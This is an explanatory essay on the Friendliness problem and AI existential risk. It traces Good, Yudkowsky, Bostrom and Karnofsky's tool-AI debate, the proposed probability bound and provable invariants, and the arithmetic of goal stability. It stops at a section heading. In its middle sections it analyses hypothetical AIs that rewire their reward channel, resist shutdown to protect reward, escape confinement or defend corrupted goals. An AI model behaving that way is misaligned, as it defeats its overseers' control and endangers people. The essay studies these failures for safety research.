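# The Friendliness Problem as an Existential Risk: What It Says and Why It Was Called Urgent

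## Where the problem came from and the ideas it uses

The Friendliness problem is the question of how to build an artificial intelligence (AI) that can improve itself, so that practically everything it might turn into is good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, set out the problem between 2001 and 2013 with colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argued that failing to solve it would probably end humanity, and that the work had to start before such machines existed. The machines were imaginary for most of that time, but in 2026 several companies are openly trying to make AI that builds better AI, so people now ask that question about real systems.

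Yudkowsky and his colleagues stated the problem several times in different ways. Their vocabulary changed less, and six terms make up most of it.

### Six terms

An AI is Friendly, with a capital F, if its effects are good for humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to plan in the real world. A traffic-control system that routes cars so that fewer people die is Friendly even if its messages to drivers are curt. The definition also covers AIs far past the human level. Yudkowsky therefore excluded any method that depends on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false, because such a method stops working once the AI gets smarter.

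The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft and a fatal crash may each affect one person, but only the victim of the theft can recover. An existential risk is a global one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded even a conventional world war, since humanity could eventually recover. He judged risk by what people know at the time, so he counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people then worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. A good argument or experiment can therefore reduce an existential risk even if nothing else in the world changes.

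The term "superintelligence" is also Bostrom's. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quote his definition: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. A superintelligence would need a similar lead in other fields, such as engineering and persuasion. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, point out that a machine would not need to be conscious to be far better than people at steering the future towards its goals.

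Recursive self-improvement happens when an AI improves itself, or designs a better successor, and the improved version then does the same. It is like a machinist using a lathe to cut the parts for a more precise lathe, then using that one to make a third, except that the machinist gets no smarter along the way. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that runs fast and goes far beyond the human level. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, since each round might bring a smaller gain than the one before and the process might stall.

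A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. A mother takes the bus to get to work, works to earn the rent, and pays the rent so that her children have a home. Her children's welfare is the final goal, or close to it, and the bus is only a means. A machine's final goal need not be so sensible. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give the example of an AI whose final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that was unproved when they wrote.

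Alignment is the newest of the six. Burden et al. call a system aligned when its behaviour fits what some chosen party values, whether that party is one person, an organisation or all of humanity. A lawyer who does exactly what a crooked client wants is aligned with the client, but the result isn't good for people. An AI aligned with its owner may likewise fall well short of Friendliness.

### From Good's machine to the Singularity Institute

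The fear that machines will replace their makers is much older than computers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline Luke Muehlhauser wrote under his forum name, begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 recommended destroying every machine before it was too late. The only mechanism Butler offered was the steady improvement of machinery. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war, was writing by 1959 that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and he already wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

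The text usually cited, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), came six years later and opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. The argument takes a few lines, which Burden et al. reprint in full. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

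"Unquestionably" is too strong. The ability to design a better machine leads to an explosion only if the designers improve at least as fast as better designs become harder to find, and the passage gives no argument that they would. Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually leave out the condition about docility.

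Good grew less hopeful over time. In 1970, according to lukeprog, he warned that switching off the power might not work, because a clever machine could influence who its operators were and eventually replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

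No such association had much of a public life until 2000, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to hurry AI along. *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Institute published in June 2001, gives its stated goal as the deliberate creation of a "seed AI", a program that starts small and improves itself past the human level. The book-length document is thus a design study by someone who meant to build the thing, and it reads like one. Yudkowsky borrowed his method from bridge-building, where the cautious engineer assumes far more traffic than anyone expects. The cautious assumption about AI was, accordingly, that it would go from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, with no human input on the way. (He also thought this the likeliest course of events, which is a separate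 claim.)

He split the work into three parts. Content is getting a particular decision right, acquisition is the ability to learn what is right, and structure is whatever makes the AI want to learn it. He thought structure was the part unique to Friendly AI, since an AI with a sound structure could correct its programmers' mistakes about content. He was also fairly optimistic about the effort required, expecting even an all-out project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI.

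Yudkowsky's example of carelessness was Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules. As far as he knew, nobody had asked whether it might improve itself out of control. He admitted that the chance was tiny, but Manhattan Project physicists had at least calculated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

*Creating Friendly AI* takes its definition of existential risk from Bostrom. Bostrom, in turn, listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, and referred readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's text for the analysis. He placed it fourth on a list ordered roughly by probability, just below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down, but he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Each author relied on the other, so a reader who found the claim in both places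 around 2002 had not found two independent sources for it.

According to Burden et al., the Institute then moved from building advanced AI towards making it safe, though they cannot say exactly when. They add that Yudkowsky regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete, so *Creating Friendly AI* is better evidence of where the problem began than of what he came to think. In 2004 he proposed that a Friendly AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer together, wherever those wishes agree. In 2005 he restated the problem in technical terms, as how to bound what a self-improving mind brings about. He published a chapter in an Oxford volume on global catastrophes in 2008 and a paper on the complexity of human values in 2011.

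The Singularity Institute's writing in these years was less apocalyptic than its reputation suggests. In one text, the Institute said it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would come, and it dismissed robot rebellion as science fiction. It saw indifference as the plausible danger, because an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live.

In December 2012 the Institute sold its name, and the following month it became MIRI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and collected most of the earlier arguments. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Burden et al. think the publicity may have helped bring in the research and money that followed. A reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, dates the switch from "friendly AI" to "AI alignment" to around 2015. The new term suited a field that had begun to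 study existing systems, and researchers could use it without taking a position on intelligence explosions.

### Why the question is live again

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) recalls that a stranger at a 2017 conference asked him, in all sincerity, when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. Academics avoided the subject then, but in November 2026 Conitzer was writing about it himself because companies had started to pursue it. One firm, Recursive, is committed entirely to self-improving AI. Conitzer names Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop as others in the field, and he reports that the large laboratories are thinking seriously about it.

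In June 2026 one of those laboratories, Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," Favaro and Clark wrote, and they did not think it inevitable. But Anthropic's model Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Each engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark think this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Better evidence comes from a narrower test, in which Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April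 2026, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People were still better at deciding which problems deserved work and which results to trust.

Anthropic's concerns about what might go wrong are close to those of 2001. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, and if such models build their successors, the faults could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of a pause, and expect that Anthropic would join one if its rivals verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reported the piece as a call for an industry-wide pause, which is a stronger position than the one they take. OpenAI had already described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its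 own successors* (2026).

Yudkowsky pictured a single program that understood its own goals and rewrote its own code, and he advised builders to state those goals explicitly so that the program could read them. The systems of 2026 are neural networks, which learn from data and contain no such list of goals. Good's guess was closer, since he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". The self-improvement loop also runs through a whole company, including its staff and computing budget. Because of these differences, an argument about the seed AI of 2001 may or may not apply to current systems.

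The people closest to the matter also disagree about what they fear. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group's task was to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with proposals that ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the members having quite different outcomes in mind.

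### The argument in five premises

Muehlhauser and Bostrom give the most compact version of the case, in seven pages, but they do not number its steps, which support different parts of the conclusion. If machines cannot far surpass us, people can probably correct bad goals as they find them. If machines easily acquire good goals, nobody needs a special theory of Friendliness, however fast the machines improve. The call to start early also assumes that useful work is possible before anyone knows what the machines will look like.

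1. A mind can improve itself far beyond us. This is Good's argument of 1965. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that the climb could be sudden, because each improvement also improves whatever is doing the improving.

2. Its goals will be harmful unless its builders take special care to make them good. Almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources, including the ones that people live on, so the machine needs no ill will to do great harm.

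3. Keeping goals good through self-change is hard. Yudkowsky required Friendliness to survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence, its picture of the world and even its philosophy.

4. Nobody can undo a failure. The usual assumption is that someone can pull the plug on a first version that misbehaves. Yudkowsky told designers to assume the opposite, under the motto "Get it right the first time".

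5. The work must therefore start before the danger is visible. Muehlhauser and Bostrom answer the objection that it is too early by pointing to economic incentives, which favour fast development over safe development. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that waiting would not make Friendliness any easier, while cheaper computing would keep making AI itself easier to build.

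## The formulation: a bound on what a self-improving mind brings about

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

A weak chess player cannot predict Garry Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov does. The weak player can still predict, with great confidence, that Kasparov will beat him. Yudkowsky discussed this puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence*, a post from October 2008. An observer too weak to tell a world champion from an ordinary grandmaster would guess the same next move for both, the best one he can find himself. Believing that Kasparov is the stronger player still changes the observer's predictions, because he puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. He has no idea which of the vast number of winning positions will come up, but a loss would count against his belief.

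Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the chapter that Oxford published two years later, used the example of a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns, but he can still predict that they will arrive, because his friend wants to get there and knows the way.

A superintelligence is assumed to be capable, so the open question is what it is trying to do. We know from the rules of chess what Kasparov is trying to do, and from his past games how good he is at it. A machine that does not exist yet has no such record, so whatever people know about its goals in advance has to come from its design.

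### The definition of January 2005

Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI* (Friendly AI), turned this idea into a requirement. The short mailing-list message starts from his notion of a "technical" model, one that makes sharp predictions. A forecast of "some weather tomorrow" is never wrong but carries no information, whereas a forecast of four to five millimetres of rain puts nearly all its probability on a small range of outcomes. Yudkowsky wanted a model of the AI that was similarly sharp, with essentially all of its probability on Friendly outcomes. The model also had to be accurate, since anyone can write down a confident one.

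In symbols, which he did not use, the requirement is:

P(outcome in F | design) ≥ 1 − e

F is the set of acceptable outcomes, where an outcome is everything that follows from switching the machine on, including whatever its successors do. What belongs in F is a separate question. The design is the AI's starting code, its starting data and the chips it runs on. The probability left for outcomes outside F is e. P is the confidence that the evidence about the design justifies, rather than a frequency counted over many trials, because there will be only one first superintelligence.

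Yudkowsky set no figure for e, but the stakes give some idea of how small it should be. If a failure would kill eight billion people, an e of one in a thousand amounts to eight million expected deaths. The inequality also needs a second condition, that the design is powerful and improves itself, because even a brick satisfies the inequality alone.

Yudkowsky proposed to secure the bound with an invariant, a property that stays the same through every self-modification. He defined Friendliness, in the technical sense, as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An optimizer is anything that steers events towards a target, so the term covers minds without assuming that they resemble ours. The builders would write the model of the AI into the AI itself and have it verify its own code. They would also allow for faulty hardware by quantifying the chance of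 error and requiring that one flipped bit not wreck the system. His precedent was Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems*, a design study of molecular machines, which gives a failure probability of 10^-64 for one logic unit.

It may be possible to prove something about a mind cleverer than oneself if its builders keep to designs they understand. Yudkowsky explained in 2006 that engineers build chips that multiply reliably in this way, even though a theorem shows that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies two numbers. Similarly, bridge-builders need only find one bridge that they can show will carry vehicles of at least 30 tons, without predicting how an arbitrary heap of girders will behave. Because they need to prove only a minimum, they can leave a safety margin and don't have to know the exact load at which the bridge would fall.

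Yudkowsky also took the method of proof from chip-making. A manufacturer cannot send out a patch for a chip with 155 million transistors, so the engineers prove the design correct beforehand. A person picks the intermediate steps, a program generates a formal proof of each one, and a simple checker verifies the result. A formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. Yudkowsky suggested, as one possibility, that an AI might check changes to its own code in the same way, but he did not work the idea out.

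### Three requirements in 2004, four problems in 2005

The definition leaves much work undone, and Yudkowsky divided that work differently in 2004 and 2005. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) listed three requirements and ranked them by difficulty. His 2005 message lists four problems without ranking them. The table matches the requirements to the problems where they correspond.

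| Requirement in 2004 | How hard he thought it in 2004 | Nearest counterpart in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a well-specified invariant in a goal system that modifies itself | "Relatively straightforward" in theory | Specify a class of invariants that a self-improving optimizer can provably keep; then build an optimizer that proves it keeps a given one |
| Choose something nice to do with the AI | About midway between the other two | "Intend something good" |
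| Design a framework for an invariant that does not automatically wipe out humanity | "The hard part" | Devise a formal procedure for translating a human intention into an invariant |

The top row from 2004 became two problems because finding properties that a machine could provably keep is mathematics, while building a machine that keeps one is engineering. The proof could rest on an assumption, such as that the ordinary axioms of arithmetic do not contradict each other. It is disputed whether any such proof can still hold after a machine modifies itself repeatedly, and the 2004 description "relatively straightforward" now looks optimistic.

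The larger change is in the bottom row. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked for a framework that would not kill everyone, and gave examples of goals that would. By 2005 he wanted a procedure that turns what the programmers mean into a formal statement, which the AI then checks against the programmers. If a programmer types a minus sign where she meant a plus, an AI that takes its code as final will pursue the opposite of what she wanted. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that treats its code as the work of a fallible person, reviews the whole process that produced it, and reports anything a human would call a mistake. He did not say how to build one, which he was "still trying to figure out". That remark is the closest he comes in the 2005 message to calling any part hard.

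This check is circular because it relies on the programmers' description of what counts as a mistake. If that description is wrong, the AI will look for the wrong things and may report no problems. Yudkowsky saw this and wanted the AI to apply the checking procedure to the procedure itself. That would catch some errors, but it would miss any error that also distorts the second check.

He was also less confident about this step than about the rest. He thought the AI might verify the match between invariant and intention with, "say, 90% probability", compared with near-certainty for the transistors. Let a be the chance that the AI fails to keep its invariant, b the chance that the invariant does not express what the programmers meant, and c the chance that they meant something bad. If none of these happens, the outcome is in F, so the probability of F is at least 1 − (a + b + c). If b is 0.1,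 the builders can guarantee no more than 90%, even if the hardware and the proof are perfect and the intentions are good. This is well short of "essentially all", and more work on the proof would not raise it.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that Friendliness, in the everyday sense of deciding what we want, was the easiest part to explain, so everyone argued about it. He compared it to explaining why you want to fly to London rather than explaining a Boeing 747. He still thought the choice of aim could ruin everything. Most revolutions fail before anyone gets to run the new state, but he thought most of those that succeed then fail at being nice. A project has to get through every stage, so a brilliant solution to one does not make up for a failure at another.

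### A true theorem about the wrong thing

An example from 2005 shows the danger in the translation step most clearly. It uses AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI receives a reward signal from outside and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. No real computer could run it, but Yudkowsky imagined a version that could be built and could improve itself. This version's designers had proved that it would always keep the invariant "maximize reward channel".

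The designers have attached a big green button to the machine, and they press it when they are pleased. They use "reward channel" to mean the button, but their formal definition has to pick out something the program can refer to, such as the memory location where the reward arrives. The AI becomes clever enough to rewrite that part of itself and connects the channel to an internal counter, which it can increase as fast as it likes. The AI is now maximising the counter, which satisfies the formal definition, so every line of the proof is still correct even though the button no longer has any effect.

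Suppose instead that the definition holds and everything works as Hutter specified. The machine then acts to keep its reward at the maximum forever, and people threaten this because they might stop pressing the button or switch the machine off. Yudkowsky expected the machine to rearrange everything within its reach to protect the reward, with no regard for human lives.

Yudkowsky's 2006 draft calls these two errors technical failure, where an AI does not work the way its builders think it does, and philosophical failure, where the builders attempt the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. The internal counter is a technical failure because the designers misunderstood what their definition referred to. The machine that guards its reward whatever the consequences is a philosophical failure if its builders wanted constant reward. It is harder to classify if they wanted contented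 people and thought the button was a good measure of contentment, and he called the categories informal and fuzzy.

Technical failure also includes bugs, where the system departs from its specification. A proof is good at ruling these out. It doesn't help with the counter, where the system meets a faulty specification, and it can't detect a bad aim. In the arithmetic above, a correct proof makes *a* small and leaves *b* and *c* unchanged.

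Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a real proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then wiring the result in as their basic emotion. Yudkowsky pointed out that a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces if its recogniser classed them as smiles. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network. He also found it absurd that a system intelligent enough to rebuild the galaxy could not tell a picture from a person.

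Hibbard was right that reinforcement learning is broader than any one algorithm, but his point about stupidity is weaker. The machine may know that a molecular smiley is not a happy person, and know what its programmers intended. That knowledge changes its behaviour only if its goal refers to their intentions, and a goal defined by a recogniser's output does not.

### How the bound differs from other kinds of assurance

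Most of the evidence people accept that a machine is safe falls short of the bound. The most common kind is testing. If a system passes three thousand random trials in a row, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in a thousand, provided that later conditions resemble the trials. That condition does not hold for a self-improving AI, which will have abilities and options after the tests that it did not have during them. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an old story, probably untrue, about an army neural network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed every test on photographs its makers had held back, then failed when the army used it, because all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Similarly, an AI that aims to produce smiles, and can at first do so only by pleasing people, will please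 them until it can produce smiles more easily another way.

Rules are another kind, and the best known are the laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, which begin by forbidding a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. If a rule forbids particular actions, a machine that searches better than the rule's author will find actions the author did not think of. A rule that forbids a result, such as harm, does constrain the outcome, but somebody has to define harm exactly, so that a machine cannot satisfy the rule in some horrible way, which is the translation problem of 2005 again.

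Confinement means keeping the AI in a sealed computer, or giving it so few connections that it cannot do much. If confinement held, the outcome might well be acceptable whatever the AI's goals. But that depends on the AI remaining unable to escape, and a self-improving AI might become able to. Yudkowsky wanted a design that would do no harm even if the AI could do anything it chose, and he treated a design that failed this test as broken, however strong the confinement.

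The bound also does not require the best possible future. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the Toyota Corolla. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange a car's atoms give a working car, so the Corolla's designers hit a very small target, even though faster and safer cars are possible. F can likewise contain many futures that fall well short of ideal. In the 2004 proposal, an AI that found human wishes too confused to make out was supposed to call a programmer or shut itself down, and Yudkowsky wanted such an attempt to fail "visibly and safely". Such a shutdown would still satisfy the bound, although the project would have failed.

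### Whether a proof could be worth trusting

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the best-known criticism of the approach. GiveWell's readers kept asking him to assess the Singularity Institute, and *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why he would not recommend it. He imagined that the Institute had built a vastly superhuman AI, had a formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly, and had asked a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. He estimated that switching the AI on would have a more than 90% chance of leading to disaster.

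Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His main evidence was a comparison with cryptography by Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong. Cryptographers prove that their schemes are secure, but even after decades of practice, the proofs often turn out to be wrong, or to rely on a formal definition of "secure" that leaves out something an attacker can use. Friendliness looks harder to define than security. Karnofsky added that the AI's picture of the world could have a flaw that showed only after the AI had already made large changes. He thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

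Readers discussed this point in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong thread. One replied that Friendliness is hard, but that not trying is worse, because an AI built without the attempt is almost certain to be unfriendly. That is a reason to try only if those are the only two choices and a failed attempt is no worse than no attempt. Others in the thread thought a failed attempt could be worse. A team that aims for Friendliness and gets one sign wrong might produce something worse than extinction, whereas a machine with an arbitrary goal would merely have no use for us.

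Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected the proof to make the AI safe. In his view, it might work if the builders prove that its goals are stable, but will certainly fail if they prove nothing, and most of the safety comes from proving the right thing. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred capable people would miss something, given that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so. That is a fair question about the 90% figure, for which Karnofsky had no derivation. But the cryptography comparison does not depend on that figure. It concerns errors in translating an idea into a definition, the step where Yudkowsky himself had hoped for about 90% reliability. They disagreed about how large b would be, and neither had a way to measure it.

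### An AI that only gives advice

Karnofsky thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and displays the best, which the driver is free to ignore. A tool calculates which action would do most for some aim and explains the result to the user, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that most software can run as a tool, so a very intelligent program probably could too. Unlike a hostile AI in a box, it would have no wants to restrain. It could even help people test ideas about Friendliness before anyone built an agent.

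He had already tried the idea on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the Institute's side. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains their call and the six weeks of emails that followed. Tallinn first worried that working out an answer is itself an activity in the world, so an adviser faced with a very hard question might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to answer it. Karnofsky replied that a prediction is a formula applied to fixed data, and that people weigh actions all the time without performing them. He could not see at what point the program would start to interfere with anything.

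A few days later Tallinn had a better argument. If the adviser cannot predict what changes to its own code would do, it is no more capable than its makers and there is no sudden leap to worry about. If it can, and makes the changes, the result is ordinary recursive self-improvement. Tallinn thought the remaining case, an adviser that could improve itself but for some reason does not, was unstable, because anyone could write a trivial "master" program that asks the adviser what to do next, does it, and asks again. His example was a program that keeps asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Together the two programs are an agent with a lethal goal, even though the adviser has no goals of its own.

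Karnofsky granted that adding such a loop was probably easy and that the adviser would be enormously dangerous, but he thought the danger came from the people using it. He argued that a greedy or malicious owner would not use research on Friendliness, and that a careful owner would not write the loop. Tallinn answered that competing groups would be under pressure not to leave their machines idle while a human decided.

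By late June, Tallinn and Karnofsky had narrowed their dispute to a probability. Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first general AI would be an adviser, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to make a different kind of AI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view but close enough. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10% just because the claim contained so many "ands", and probably below 1% given the other evidence. The number of conditions alone does not justify a figure below 10%. If the three are independent and equally likely, their combined probability falls below 10% only when each is less likely than about 46%, so Tallinn must have doubted the conditions themselves. Karnofsky's position was still harder to defend, because 99% confidence in all three requires about 99.7% confidence in each.

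Yudkowsky added in 2012 that giving advice can do harm even without a loop. The program has to choose among possible reports, so it needs a standard for a good one. Suppose the standard is that the user ends up with accurate beliefs and an inexpensive cure. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that he will certainly die of it soon. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The example, which he adapted from a reader's, is far-fetched, but it shows that the builders of an advice-giving program still have to say precisely what they want.

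Later practice has fit Tallinn's view of what owners would do better than Karnofsky's. Anthropic's engineers still merge the code that Claude writes, which keeps a human between the advice and the action, but at their pace in 2026 nobody can check each change as closely as a driver can check a suggested route.

### Where an engineer would begin

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the 2011 call. He suspected that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply at all to what actually happened. The philosopher Colin Allen made a more practical complaint in 2012, when a collection of essays reprinted part of Yudkowsky's chapter. Allen wrote that the advice to pick the right target and make sure the system hits it was impossible to fault, but about as useful as telling an investor to buy low and sell high. Engineers start with an existing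 platform as well as a target, then repeatedly change and test it, and Yudkowsky had not said which platform to start from. Allen added that the dangers might differ a good deal between machines that reason from explicit principles and machines that learn from the bottom up, and between descendants of self-driving cars and descendants of military robots.

A requirement doesn't have to include a design to be useful. Requiring a bridge to hold at least 30 tons doesn't tell anyone how to build it, but it does let an inspector reject a bad one, and the reward-channel example shows that the bound can be used to reject a proposed AI in the same way. The 2005 message also gives researchers more to start from than the chapter Allen was reviewing, since a mathematician can work on classes of provable invariants without waiting for a machine. Still, Allen's complaint about platforms has held up well.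 Yudkowsky's route to the bound needs a goal that somebody can write down and code that somebody can reason about, and a neural network trained on data has neither in any obvious form. An engineer at an AI company today could agree that the inequality fairly states what she wants and still have no way to calculate e for her system.

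## Can good goals survive a billion changes?

Yudkowsky's bound depends on an invariant holding through every change the AI makes to itself. According to a well-known argument, this should be the easy part, because an AI with good goals would have its own reason to keep them.

### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the argument with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people. If someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill, he will probably refuse it, because he judges the pill by the values he has now. An AI deciding whether to change its own code is in the same position. Suppose its final goal is U, and a change would make it pursue V instead. It judges the change by how much U it expects to get, and a future self that pursues V will usually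 produce less U than one that pursues U, so it will usually reject the change.

If this is right, the builders have to find a mind that prefers to be Friendly among all the minds they could build. That AI will then look after its own Friendliness, and it won't need a conscience module to hold it back from what it prefers to do.

The argument works equally well for bad goals. It also covers only the preferences an agent cares about keeping. In *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, the blogger Artir (2016) mentions not being able to keep down Spanish omelette. Artir would gladly take a cheap pill to fix this, but would never take a pill that made killing seem a good way to get ahead.

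The argument holds only if the AI correctly predicts what its changes will do. Yudkowsky and colleagues state this condition themselves, and it is the argument's weak point. Gandhi refuses the pill because he knows what it would do to him. If the label said "better memory" and the pill also made him slightly crueller, he might well take it. An AI that rewrites the way it learns could make the same mistake.

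Yudkowsky had described what might follow in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions that he posted in 2008 during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. By default, he expected researchers with shallow insight to build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes would make it more capable overall, but some would also shift its values. Eventually it would become clever enough to guarantee that further changes preserved its values, which would then stay fixed wherever they had drifted. A Friendly AI would avoid this by never making a change that might alter its values. Its builders would need techniques strong enough to guarantee that its values stayed the same through a billion changes in a row.

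He stated these positions without arguing for them. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) gives a reason to expect the drift. An AI that is smart enough to modify itself cleanly will tend to do so without being told. But an intelligence explosion might begin with cruder systems, such as those that rewrite themselves with genetic algorithms, which try out variations and keep whatever scores best. Nothing in that process protects a goal. The Gandhi argument therefore applies only once an AI understands itself well enough. By then its goals may already have changed, and the AI would preserve the changed goals permanently.

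The guarantee Yudkowsky wanted in 2008 was also narrower than the one he had defined in 2005. It covered what the AI searches for when it chooses an action, not what the action leads to. Yudkowsky and colleagues explain the difference with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Inspecting the program might establish that it looks for winning positions, but not that it will beat Kasparov. So even an AI that keeps its goals through a billion changes meets the 2005 bound on outcomes only if someone also shows that those goals lead to acceptable results.

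### The arithmetic of a billion changes

Suppose each change independently has the same probability p of corrupting the AI's goals. The goals then survive one change with probability 1 − p and n changes with probability (1 − p)^n. Yudkowsky did not derive his figure of a billion, and the 2010 paper refers to a million, so the table gives both.

| Chance of corruption per change | Survival after a million changes | Survival after a billion changes |
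|---|---|---|
| One in a million (10^-6) | 37% | About 10^-434, or effectively none |
| One in a billion (10^-9) | 99.9% | 37% |
| One in 100 billion (10^-11) | 99.999% | 99% |

An error rate of one in a million would be excellent in most kinds of engineering, but it is far too high for a billion changes, where it would produce about a thousand errors. Testing cannot confirm that the rate is low enough, because showing that it is below 10^-11 would take about 300 billion trials in a row without an error.

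Yudkowsky proposed avoiding a separate risk for each change. Computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic, so an AI could in principle prove that each change is safe, using the same proof-checker every time. The main risk would then be that the checker or its axioms are wrong. If the probability of that is q, and a sound checker approves no harmful changes, the goals survive with probability 1 − q, whether the AI makes a thousand changes or a billion. For a 99% chance of survival, q can be as high as 1%. In this respect, errors with a common cause are much better than independent ones. But a faulty checker may approve a bad change on the first day, and running it again will not reveal the fault.

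The risk per change might also fall as the AI gets better at checking its own work. The chance that at least one change goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. If the first change has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong and each later change has half the risk of the one before, that sum never exceeds one in 500, so the goals have at least a 99.8% chance of surviving any number of changes. Halving the risk every time is an optimistic assumption, but it shows that a large number of changes does not by itself make failure likely. Nearly all the risk in this example comes from the earliest changes, when the AI is least able to check its work.

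Repair helps if it catches corruptions before they take effect. If it catches a fraction r of them, the risk per change drops from p to p(1 − r). At one corruption per million changes, 99% survival over a billion changes requires catching 99.999% of corruptions. Repair is much harder once a corrupted version is running. By the Gandhi argument, an AI whose goals have already changed will protect the new ones and resist attempts to restore the old ones, just as Gandhi refuses the pill.

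The formula counts every corruption as a total loss. If a slightly wrong goal leads to only slightly worse results than the right one, the table overstates the danger.

### Why an agent cannot simply vouch for its successor

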